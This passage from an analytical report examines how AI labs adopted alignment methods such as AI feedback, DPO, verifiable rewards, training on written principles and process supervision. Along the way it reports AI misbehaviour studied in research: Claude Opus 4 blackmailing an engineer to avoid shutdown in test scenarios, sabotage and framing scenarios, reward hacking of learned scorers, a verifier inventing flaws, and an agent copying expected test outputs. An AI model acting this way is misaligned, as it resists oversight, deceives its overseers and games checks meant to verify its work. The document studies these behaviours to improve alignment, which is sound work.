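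OpenAI had become suspicious when the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. o3 had struggled with all 138, so the rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, and the best model was only about 19 percentage points short of a perfect score.

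OpenAI also found that its own model and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, evidently because those problems were in their training data. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the test rather than more skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models' scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents did much of the checking of the tasks, which suggests that labs will find bad benchmarks sooner.

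This is strong evidence that a lab can abandon a benchmark, even one it helped create. It is weaker evidence against the feedback argument, because both benchmarks measured whether the final code passed a set of tests, and labs use the same check as the reward in RLVR. SWE-bench therefore resembles RLVR about as closely as Arena resembles RLHF, and replacing one version with another did not change that.

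In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. On those tasks, a model trained to complete the whole task would score no higher than one that did only what the tests covered.

Some newer benchmarks do change what counts as success. OpenAI points to GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the whole result. Arena now also ranks models on longer jobs that users give to AI agents, and it recorded more than 160,000 such tasks in one week. Both measure useful work better than a single vote or a set of code tests. But a reviewer who sees only the finished work could still miss a mistake in how the model produced it.

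### Benchmarks from companies that sell training data

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the data vendor Scale AI developed SWE-Bench Pro. Mercor has built APEX Agents, a benchmark for professional work, according to Sacra's *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*. These companies know a lot about writing hard tasks and can afford experts. They also profit if a benchmark exposes a weakness that their data can fix.

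A vendor could go further and sell training tasks that resemble its test. Its customers' scores would then rise, making the data look good. There is no public evidence that Scale or Mercor has done this. Outsiders can't easily rule this out when a vendor keeps its test questions private, a practice that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines. But publishing the questions allows models to learn the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI now favours privately written tasks for that reason. An outside auditor with access to both the test and the vendor's training data could check for overlap without making either public.

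OpenAI's behaviour suggests that buyers don't automatically accept a vendor's measure. It recommended Scale's benchmark several months after it had begun phasing out its work with Scale, and dropped the benchmark after finding faults in it. Vendors may still influence which benchmarks exist, because they have more reason to create tests that favour their own products. A vendor that sells simulated offices benefits from a test of office work. No vendor sells an interpretability-based signal, so none gains much from a test that would show the value of one. This argument rests on incentives, and universities and nonprofits can create the tests that vendors don't.

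### Which tests would show the value of better oversight?

A useful test would include cases where the usual judge is likely to be wrong but the testers know the truth. For example, testers could plant 20 errors in 100 long reports written by a model, then ask reviewers to find them with and without help from the new method. If reviewers found 8 errors unaided and 14 with help, without raising more false alarms, the result would show that the method was useful even if the model's score on ordinary benchmarks stayed the same.

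To judge a training method, the lab would also need two versions of one model that differed only in that method. Public leaderboards can't isolate a method's effect because they compare finished products that differ in many ways. The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with AI agents. A lab might learn from a poor result that something is wrong with its model, but not whether debate or process supervision would have prevented it. The lab could find out by running a similar measurement on two such versions of its own model.

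Other tests cover parts of the problem. OpenAI checks for sycophancy, and researchers have built benchmarks for reward models and for finding the first wrong step in a solution. HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, reports several measures side by side. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise its designers for trying to stop accuracy from crowding out the other measures.

A test also has to affect decisions. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it was already working on evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. A method that improved those results would have had a measurable benefit, but the team developing it might still have lost the competition for staff and computing time to a team that improved a score on which a launch depended.

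## How fast have labs replaced alignment methods in the past?

If existing data, software and tests strongly discouraged change, labs should have been slow to change their alignment methods. One measure of their speed is the number of months between a method's publication and the release of the first model trained with it. RLHF took about four and a half years, from June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from people's comparisons of short video clips, to January 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT. Later changes took months, and labs used some methods in products before describing them publicly.

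### AI feedback in place of human harmlessness labels

In 2022 Anthropic already had a working human-feedback operation and published about 160,000 of its raters' comparisons. That December, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how the company could do without the comparisons about harm.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge model compares them using one of 16 principles, such as picking the less harmful answer. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label, so a label can be 70 per cent for A instead of simply A.

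This produced 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness. Anthropic kept its 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF. People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts for earlier projects, and a model had written the rest.

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023 (*Introducing Claude*, 2023), and *Claude's Constitution* confirms that the company had trained it with this method. The three-month gap understates the work involved, because Anthropic had invented the method and business partners had been testing Claude for months before the release.

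People who compared the models found the one trained with an AI judge less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels. The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under instructions that led raters to reward evasive replies, then told raters in the new test to prefer answers that explained an objection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than the AI judge. But with an AI judge, a lab that changes its mind about what a good refusal looks like can edit a principle and relabel everything, instead of briefing human raters again and waiting for new batches. Anthropic gave the time saved as one reason for developing the method.

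Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a cleaner comparison at Google by training copies of one small model with either human or AI labels and asking people to judge the outputs.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
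| Estimated cost per comparison | $0.67 | $0.06 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. At these prices, Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness labels would have cost about $122,000 from people and $11,000 from a model. This estimate assumes that ordinary crowd workers read about 300 words per comparison, and it excludes the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. A saving of $111,000 is small for a leading lab, so Anthropic probably cared more about speed and ease of revision than about the price of a label.

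Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (68 per cent against 76 per cent for helpful replies). The final models were still equally good, which is another example of objective mismatch.

One weakness of the study is that the AI judge was much larger than the model being trained, which may have improved partly by learning from a model that writes better. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries 68 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they left out the reward model and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well.

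Lambert says AI feedback has since become a default in post-training, and he recommends it to teams that are just starting. He expects larger operations to add human data eventually, because human labels, though noisy, are less biased. Many labs, then, have added AI judges but kept their human-feedback pipelines.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method (DPO) starts from the exact solution given earlier, in which the best model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Solving that for the reward gives

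r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor for the prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out:

P(A beats B) = σ(β · log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β · log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)))

Suppose β is 1, and training so far has doubled the model's probability of writing answer A and halved its probability of writing B. The difference between the two terms is log 4, or about 1.39, so the formula gives A an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, using the language model's own probabilities instead of a reward model. Training then raises that figure if the rater chose A and lowers it if the rater chose B.

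DPO saves a lot of computing. OpenAI used about twelve times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on instruction tuning for its largest InstructGPT models, according to figures in *Large Language Models* (2026). Much of it goes to generating new answers during training, which DPO doesn't need. Early evidence of DPO's quality was encouraging but modest. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, and PPO's won 57 per cent. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters.

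The DPO paper appeared in May 2023. The French start-up Mistral released Mixtral Instruct, trained with DPO, in December, a little over six months later. Meta followed with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Alibaba with Qwen 2 in June. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta, which had the equipment for PPO, tried both methods and found that DPO needed less computing power at large scale and performed better. This is a fairly clear case of an established lab testing a newcomer's method against its own and switching.

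When Meta and Alibaba adopted DPO, they replaced their training algorithm but kept the raters, the comparisons and the reward model. Both companies used the reward model to choose training examples. In Alibaba's second round of training, as Chalkidis describes it, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. Meta also kept buying comparisons, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an extra task for Meta's raters, which was to edit the better answer or tell the model how to improve it.

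### Rewards from automatic checks

The move to RLVR removed more. Researchers had used software tests as a reward for code-writing models by 2022, but the idea became central to leading models in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. Tülu 3 followed in November, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 with an account of how it had made them.

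DeepSeek trained both with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024. PPO needs a critic about as large as the model in training. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to one question and compares each answer with the rest of the group. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula:

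advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right, a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one gives a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The lab therefore needs problems that the model gets right only some of the time, but nobody has to compare answers.

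R1-Zero is the clearest case because DeepSeek trained it without instruction tuning, human comparisons, a reward model or a critic. DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only from bulk text, and used simple rules to check whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

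R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of worked examples and ended it with a stage in which reward models scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek had dropped preference training for mathematics and code but went back to it for the behaviour people usually mean by alignment.

RLVR therefore shows that labs can quickly overhaul how they train models for capability. It's weaker evidence that they can do the same for alignment, because a lab can adopt RLVR for mathematics without changing its safety data.

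### Training on written principles

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, released in May 2025, the vast majority of its alignment data was still ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4 could already act as an agent. In a test with a fictional scenario where an engineer was about to shut the model down, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

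Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in the training rather than from anything the training taught: in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from bulk text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. This is the best public example of an alignment pipeline lagging behind a lab's other work. Anthropic may not have been careless, however. Claude 4 was the first model family it audited for alignment during training, so it may not have known earlier that its chat data was no longer enough. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, that would make the lag second-degree path dependence.

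The researchers then tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often it took a harmful action in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with answers that also reason about values | About 3% |
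| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |

The last dataset was 28 times smaller than the one above it and much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It also improved the model's results on a broader alignment audit, which the test-like scenarios did not. Most of the benefit came from a second pass in which an AI revised each answer to bring it closer to Anthropic's written principles. Without this pass, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent.

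Anthropic's team tried using the company's old RLHF reward model to pick good examples for the second row of the table. The result was even worse than 15 per cent, apparently because the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such scenarios. A lab that judged new data by its old reward model could have dismissed the whole approach.

Another set of experiments trained models on documents instead of conversations. The models learned from texts about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well, just as they would from bulk text. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and models with this training kept their advantage over models without it through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later alignment training can adopt different values if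 they are first trained on documents about different principles.

The remedy that took the least work was to reuse Anthropic's existing chat exercises about harmful requests. The team added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved faster on the three scenarios.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, six months after Claude 4 and six months before the study. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score proves little, because Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods grew out of Anthropic's infrastructure and that other labs may get different results.

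Anthropic also changed its principles. In 2023 it used a list of short, separate rules and found that much longer and more specific ones tended to make the results worse. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic says Claude uses the text to write training documents and conversations and to rank possible answers. These rankings are the same kind of data that raters produce, so this part of the process still fits a conventional reward model.

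OpenAI had made a similar move earlier. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. A model given the relevant rules writes example answers along with its reasoning, and an AI judge keeps the good ones. OpenAI trains the new model on these examples without showing it the rules, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that can read the rules. No one has to write or label the examples by hand. Here too, OpenAI had used the method in a product, o1, before publishing it. More recently, OpenAI has mixed a small share of exercises on beneficial traits into an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning run, and reports that the model's alignment improved beyond those exercises.

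### Did labs with less equipment move first?

If labelling and evaluation infrastructure slows a lab down, labs with large human-feedback operations should have adopted new methods later than labs without them. The table lists early releases from both groups. The dates come from the companies' announcements, and earlier uses may have gone unreported.

| Change | Labs with large human-feedback operations | Labs without |
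|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | Hugging Face's Zephyr, October 2023 |
| DPO | Meta's Llama 3, April 2024 | Zephyr, October 2023; Mistral's Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 |
| RLVR | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Tülu 3, November 2024; DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |
| Written rules or principles | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023; OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | No clear public example |

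The smaller teams were about six months ahead of established labs on DPO, but established labs led the other three changes. The lab that led the change to AI feedback was replacing data it had paid for and still owned. This is evidence against strong lock-in inside individual labs.

DPO is a less convincing exception than it first seems. It appeals most to teams that are short of computing power, and Hugging Face and Mistral had far less of it than Meta. They would probably have adopted DPO first even if Meta had never hired raters. For RLVR, computing power distorts the comparison in the other direction, because the method requires a model to write enormous numbers of answers. OpenAI may have led only because it had enough computing power for the experiments, and that advantage could be masking a lock-in effect.

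Anthropic is hard to classify as either a new or an established lab. It was a young company in 2022, but its founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on RLHF, so it already had an established lab's skills.

Newer labs also borrow from older ones. Hugging Face trained Zephyr on comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, so it avoided hiring raters partly because OpenAI had already hired them. OpenAI's o1 showed other labs that long reasoning was worth pursuing before they had to invest in it, and DeepSeek's open recipe then made the method easier for both old and new labs to copy. With so much copying, a similar pace of adoption at old and new labs doesn't prove that labelling and evaluation infrastructure has no effect.

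One sign suggests that newer labs move further away from human labelling once they start replacing it. By 2026, DeepSeek reported using few human annotations, while Anthropic was still paying people to compare answers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much weight it gives those comparisons.

### Easy to adopt, or worth adopting?

In all of these changes, labs could reuse much of what they already had. Labs that adopted AI feedback kept the reward model and the training code, and those that adopted DPO kept the preference comparisons. With RLVR, they kept the reinforcement-learning software and could draw on existing collections of problems. Training on principles uses AI judges and ordinary text training. Methods may therefore spread quickly when they fit labs' existing tools and data.

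The same changes also benefited labs. AI labels were cheaper, DPO needed less computing power, and RLVR made models much better at mathematics and code. OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment made o1 harder to trick and reduced needless refusals, which annoy customers. Because the changes that spread were both easy to adopt and beneficial, we can't tell from them which property mattered more.

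The more informative cases are methods that either reused existing infrastructure or offered labs a large benefit, but not both. They suggest that the benefit matters more. RL environments required new software, new kinds of data and new vendors, yet leading labs bought them on a large scale within about two years because they wanted capable agents. Most of the variants of preference training in Hugging Face's toolkit reuse almost all of the existing infrastructure, but few people adopted them. Adding tool descriptions to Anthropic's chat exercises took little work, but the company did it only after an audit revealed an embarrassing failure.

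RLHF's slow start fits either explanation. It needed raters, interfaces and reward models that didn't yet exist for language models, but it also needed a language model capable enough to be worth aligning. If we count from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in mid-2020, the delay was about one and a half years rather than four and a half.

Looking only at changes that happened may also make labs seem more flexible than they are, because methods that no lab adopted have no release date and so can't be counted. None of these precedents covers the hardest case, a method that needs new judges, software and tests and whose main benefit is catching errors that customers don't notice.

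## Did labelling costs hold back process supervision?

In May 2023 OpenAI reported that a reward model was better at picking out correct mathematics solutions when it was trained on labels for every step, and released the labels. Yet over the next two years, the labs that published recipes for reasoning models mostly rewarded final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., October 2025) still described conventional alignment as dominated by reward models that judge only the result. Papers on process supervision usually attribute this to the price of step labels. If they are right, the supply of judgements has held back one of the three alternatives, although a high price alone isn't lock-in.

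### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms and writes a three-step solution. A process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1, estimating the chance that the step is correct. The scores here are invented.

| Step | Rater's label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction is 16/64. | Correct | 0.98 |
| Cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom. | Wrong | 0.05 |
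| That leaves 1/4. | None, because the rater stops at the first mistake | 0.90 |

A solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, so an outcome check gives it full marks, and training makes the model more likely to cancel digits. The same trick would turn 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. Process supervision scores each step, and multiplying those scores gives the solution about 0.04 out of 1, so training discourages the trick.

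Outcome scoring is also crude when the answer is wrong. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the six good steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, applies the same advantage to every token of an answer.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, and it used primary-school problems. Raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. One model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right answer to a problem about face masks.

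Out of 1,000 problems, the best model trained directly on final answers would get about 834 right, 103 of them through faulty reasoning. The best model trained with step labels would get 871 right, 33 of them through faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

This improvement was also possible without step labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the raters' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time. Training against it cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

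OpenAI's study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), used harder problems, a model based on GPT-4 and far more labels. Workers supplied through Scale AI produced its dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least three-quarters of 30 test questions. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because labels on obvious mistakes would have improved it little. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

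OpenAI's system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems when the finished reward model chose among many candidate solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and hoped it would encourage others to adopt the method.

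The researchers did not train the language model against these rewards. RewardBench 2 later showed that how well an ordinary reward model picks answers is a poor guide to results in reinforcement learning. The two reward models had also been trained on different sets of solutions, and the researchers couldn't easily use human raters to separate the effect of the labels from that of the solutions because of "the high cost of collecting human feedback". They instead used their large reward model to label data for smaller ones, and step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Their use of a model in place of human raters is the clearest documented case of labelling costs limiting research on process supervision.

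OpenAI did not publish what it paid for the labels. The workers labelled 101,599 solutions, including some whose labels OpenAI later discarded. If each solution took five minutes at $50 an hour, the total would be about $420,000. At ten minutes and $100 an hour, it would be $1.7 million. Few university groups could pay that, but a leading lab could. Lambert estimates that Meta spent several times as much on preference data for Llama 3.1.

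### Step labels without people

Seven months later, a group that included DeepSeek staff published a way to avoid human step labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a model continue a solution several times from each step and checked how many continuations reached the known answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that did, so three out of eight gives 0.375. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reached the answer and 0 otherwise.

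This measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right. In the fraction example, a model that continues after cancelling the sixes will probably write 1/4, so the method would label the bad step as good. More attempts can make hard labels worse. A model with a 10 per cent chance of recovering from a mistake on each attempt will recover at least once in 34 per cent of cases with four attempts and in 57 per cent with eight. Compared with the researchers' own labels for 160 steps, hard labels from four attempts were 86 per cent accurate, and further attempts lowered the accuracy.

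The labels were still useful. Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised a small model's score on the MATH benchmark from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3. With open models, the automatic labels also worked better than PRM800K. The researchers attributed this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions, which came from a GPT-4 model and looked unlike those of open models. Like preference data, step labels therefore work best on answers from the model being trained.

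*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later compared labels from repeated completions with the human labels in PRM800K. The two sets of labels agreed only 61 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Larger models did no better overall, and a model that is good at correcting itself can hide an earlier mistake by recovering from it.

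*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) went further and dropped step labels altogether. It defines the reward for an answer as the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, as in DPO, and trains it on whether whole answers are right. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each step's share of the sum can serve as its reward. The resulting reward model beat a baseline built like Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the data, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further.

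By 2026 researchers could do without answer keys too. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) put a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives each sign. If the model gives the first step of the fraction example a 95 per cent chance of a plus and the second step a 20 per cent chance, the probability that the second step contains the first mistake is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. The researchers score several solutions together, which makes these judgements more reliable, and train a reward model to match them.

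*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a method that trains a model to check the steps of a solution using only outcome labels. The model reasons about the solution, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. It gets no feedback on its step labels, but checking the steps helps with the prediction, so training improved its step checking. When the model had to give its labels without reasoning first, its step checking barely improved.

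ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. Its score, F1, is high only if the model does well at both.

| Training signal | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Human step labels from PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's automatic labels | 28.9 |
| Outcome labels, with implicit step rewards | 41.5 |
| No labels (Gadetsky and colleagues) | About 48 |
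| Outcome labels on 3,200 solutions, with TIPS | 85.2 |

These reward models are built on different language models, so the table isn't a fair comparison. The model behind the TIPS result scored 60.3 before any of this training, which was already higher than the older model's score after training on human labels. Even so, a small team can now get a better step checker from 3,200 right-or-wrong labels than from the public set of 800,000 human labels.

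### Why did DeepSeek give up on step rewards?

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several AI projects, summarises its reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. The scorer then needs retraining, which complicates the pipeline.

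Each line is a step in school mathematics, but steps are harder to define in the output of a reasoning model, which may write thousands of words of guesses, doubts about them and new attempts. A wrong guess that the model soon rejects may be a sensible part of the search, and a scorer that penalised every wrong guess would discourage exploration.

Reward hacking affects other learned scorers as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it in DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, where training for a higher score could damage performance on complex reasoning. A fixed rule that compares an answer with a key leaves much less to exploit. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using a reward model trained on human step labels, training collapsed within 50 updates. Their unsupervised reward model held up for that model, but another model of the same size eventually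 exploited both reward models. So better human labels would not necessarily have solved DeepSeek's problem.

DeepSeek's objections did not include the price of human labels. The company had little reason to raise this, because some of its staff had worked on Math-Shepherd and knew how to produce labels automatically. That method uses a lot of computing power, though. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions from each step means generating up to 80 extra passages of reasoning, while an outcome check compares one answer with a key.

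### Step checking returns where answer keys fail

Outcome rewards work poorly on very hard problems. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight will be wrong about 66 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the reward. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model got no reward on 45.6 per cent of the MATH training problems and on 82.9 per cent of a harder set.

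VeriGate uses step scores only for problems where all of the model's answers are wrong. If at least one is right, the reward comes from the answer check as usual. When all are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The algorithm then compares these totals with the average for that problem, so a model gains nothing from a style of writing that raises every score equally. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion. A weakness is that VeriGate relies on the step scorer for the hardest problems, where such scorers were least reliable in the researchers' own tests.

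Proofs are a more important case because they have no final answer to compare with a key. In November 2025, ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to checking reasoning with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025). The paper reported that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted obviously flawed ones. DeepSeek had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

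The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the flaws it reported were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. About a quarter of that model's reward depended on how well it judged its own work.

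As the proofs improved, people took longer to find mistakes in them. DeepSeek therefore ran the verifier many times on each proof and kept only the flaws that most of the follow-up checks confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human annotation. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

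DeepSeek's design avoids having to define a step, because the verifier processes the whole proof and locates any flaw itself. It also shows that a lab may need few human judgements. Experts supplied the initial scores, and DeepSeek used computing power instead of experts for most of the remaining work.

### What caused the delay?

The tests set out earlier give little support for lock-in. The evidence is mixed on whether process supervision works better. Step labels clearly helped in choosing among finished solutions, but in reinforcement learning the early gains over outcome rewards were only about two percentage points, and step scorers were easy to exploit. Step scorers have since improved a great deal, so the weak early results may partly reflect how little work had gone into the scorers.

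Existing infrastructure was hardly an obstacle to process supervision. OpenAI got its step labels through Scale, its longtime supplier of preference data. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model in a standard language-model pipeline "without any special accommodations". Open toolkits and rating interfaces for step labels followed.

Newer labs did not adopt process supervision sooner either. OpenAI, which had one of the largest human-feedback operations, built the best-known set of step labels, while DeepSeek, which had invested much less in human feedback, tried step rewards and dropped them. If a lab's existing infrastructure were the main obstacle, DeepSeek would have been more likely than OpenAI to adopt process supervision.

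Labelling costs explain a good part of the slow start in 2022 and 2023, especially outside the leading labs. They explain little of the delay after Math-Shepherd, because labs could then use computing power instead of human labour. Most of that later delay probably comes from RLVR, which was cheaper and improved mathematics and code without any step labels. Weak results from step scorers account for much of the rest. These two causes are hard to separate, because labs might have worked harder to fix step scorers without RLVR as a substitute.

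The order of events supports this ranking. DeepSeek dropped step rewards for problems with checkable answers, then went back to checking reasoning for proofs, which can't be graded with an answer key. This inference rests on one company's published work. OpenAI has never disclosed enough about how it trained o1 to show whether it used step labels, so some of the apparent delay may only be a lack of publication.

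### Honest reasoning needs different labels

Any label that predicts success can help a lab get more right answers, but training a model to reason honestly requires labels that mark a bad step as bad even when it leads to success. Suppose a coding agent finds the expected outputs of a test and copies them into its program. Every continuation from that step passes the test, so Math-Shepherd's method would label the step as good. TIPS would not lead the checker to flag the step either, because the outcome label is also positive.

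Fan and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. TIPS raised its best model's score by 25 points on mathematics but by only about 5 on finding the first error in agents' work, where success depends less directly on each step. With a weaker model, predictions of the outcome kept improving while the step labels got worse.

Uesato and colleagues expected outcomes and good reasoning to diverge more outside mathematics, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. If people judge each action when it happens, the assistant gains nothing from changing what users will want later. But they have to understand each action to judge it, and Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer.

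Labelling costs could still be an obstacle to honest reasoning, because the automatic substitutes measure the wrong thing. But cost is unlikely to be the only obstacle. Even at the higher estimate of $1.7 million, a set of labels as large as PRM800K would cost a leading lab under 0.2 per cent of the roughly $1 billion it spends on data each year. Labs may have bought few such labels because their benchmarks don't measure sound reasoning, or because they doubt that the labels would work. A model's written steps need not match the computation that produced its answer, so rewarding good steps could teach it to write more convincing explanations without changing how it reaches its answers.

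## What has slowed the use of debate in training?

People can check a school mathematics solution line by line, but labs increasingly want to train models on work that is too long or too specialised for that. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed having a second model look for flaws in the first model's answer. A judge who couldn't have found the flaws alone then decides whether they are real.

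### One round of debate

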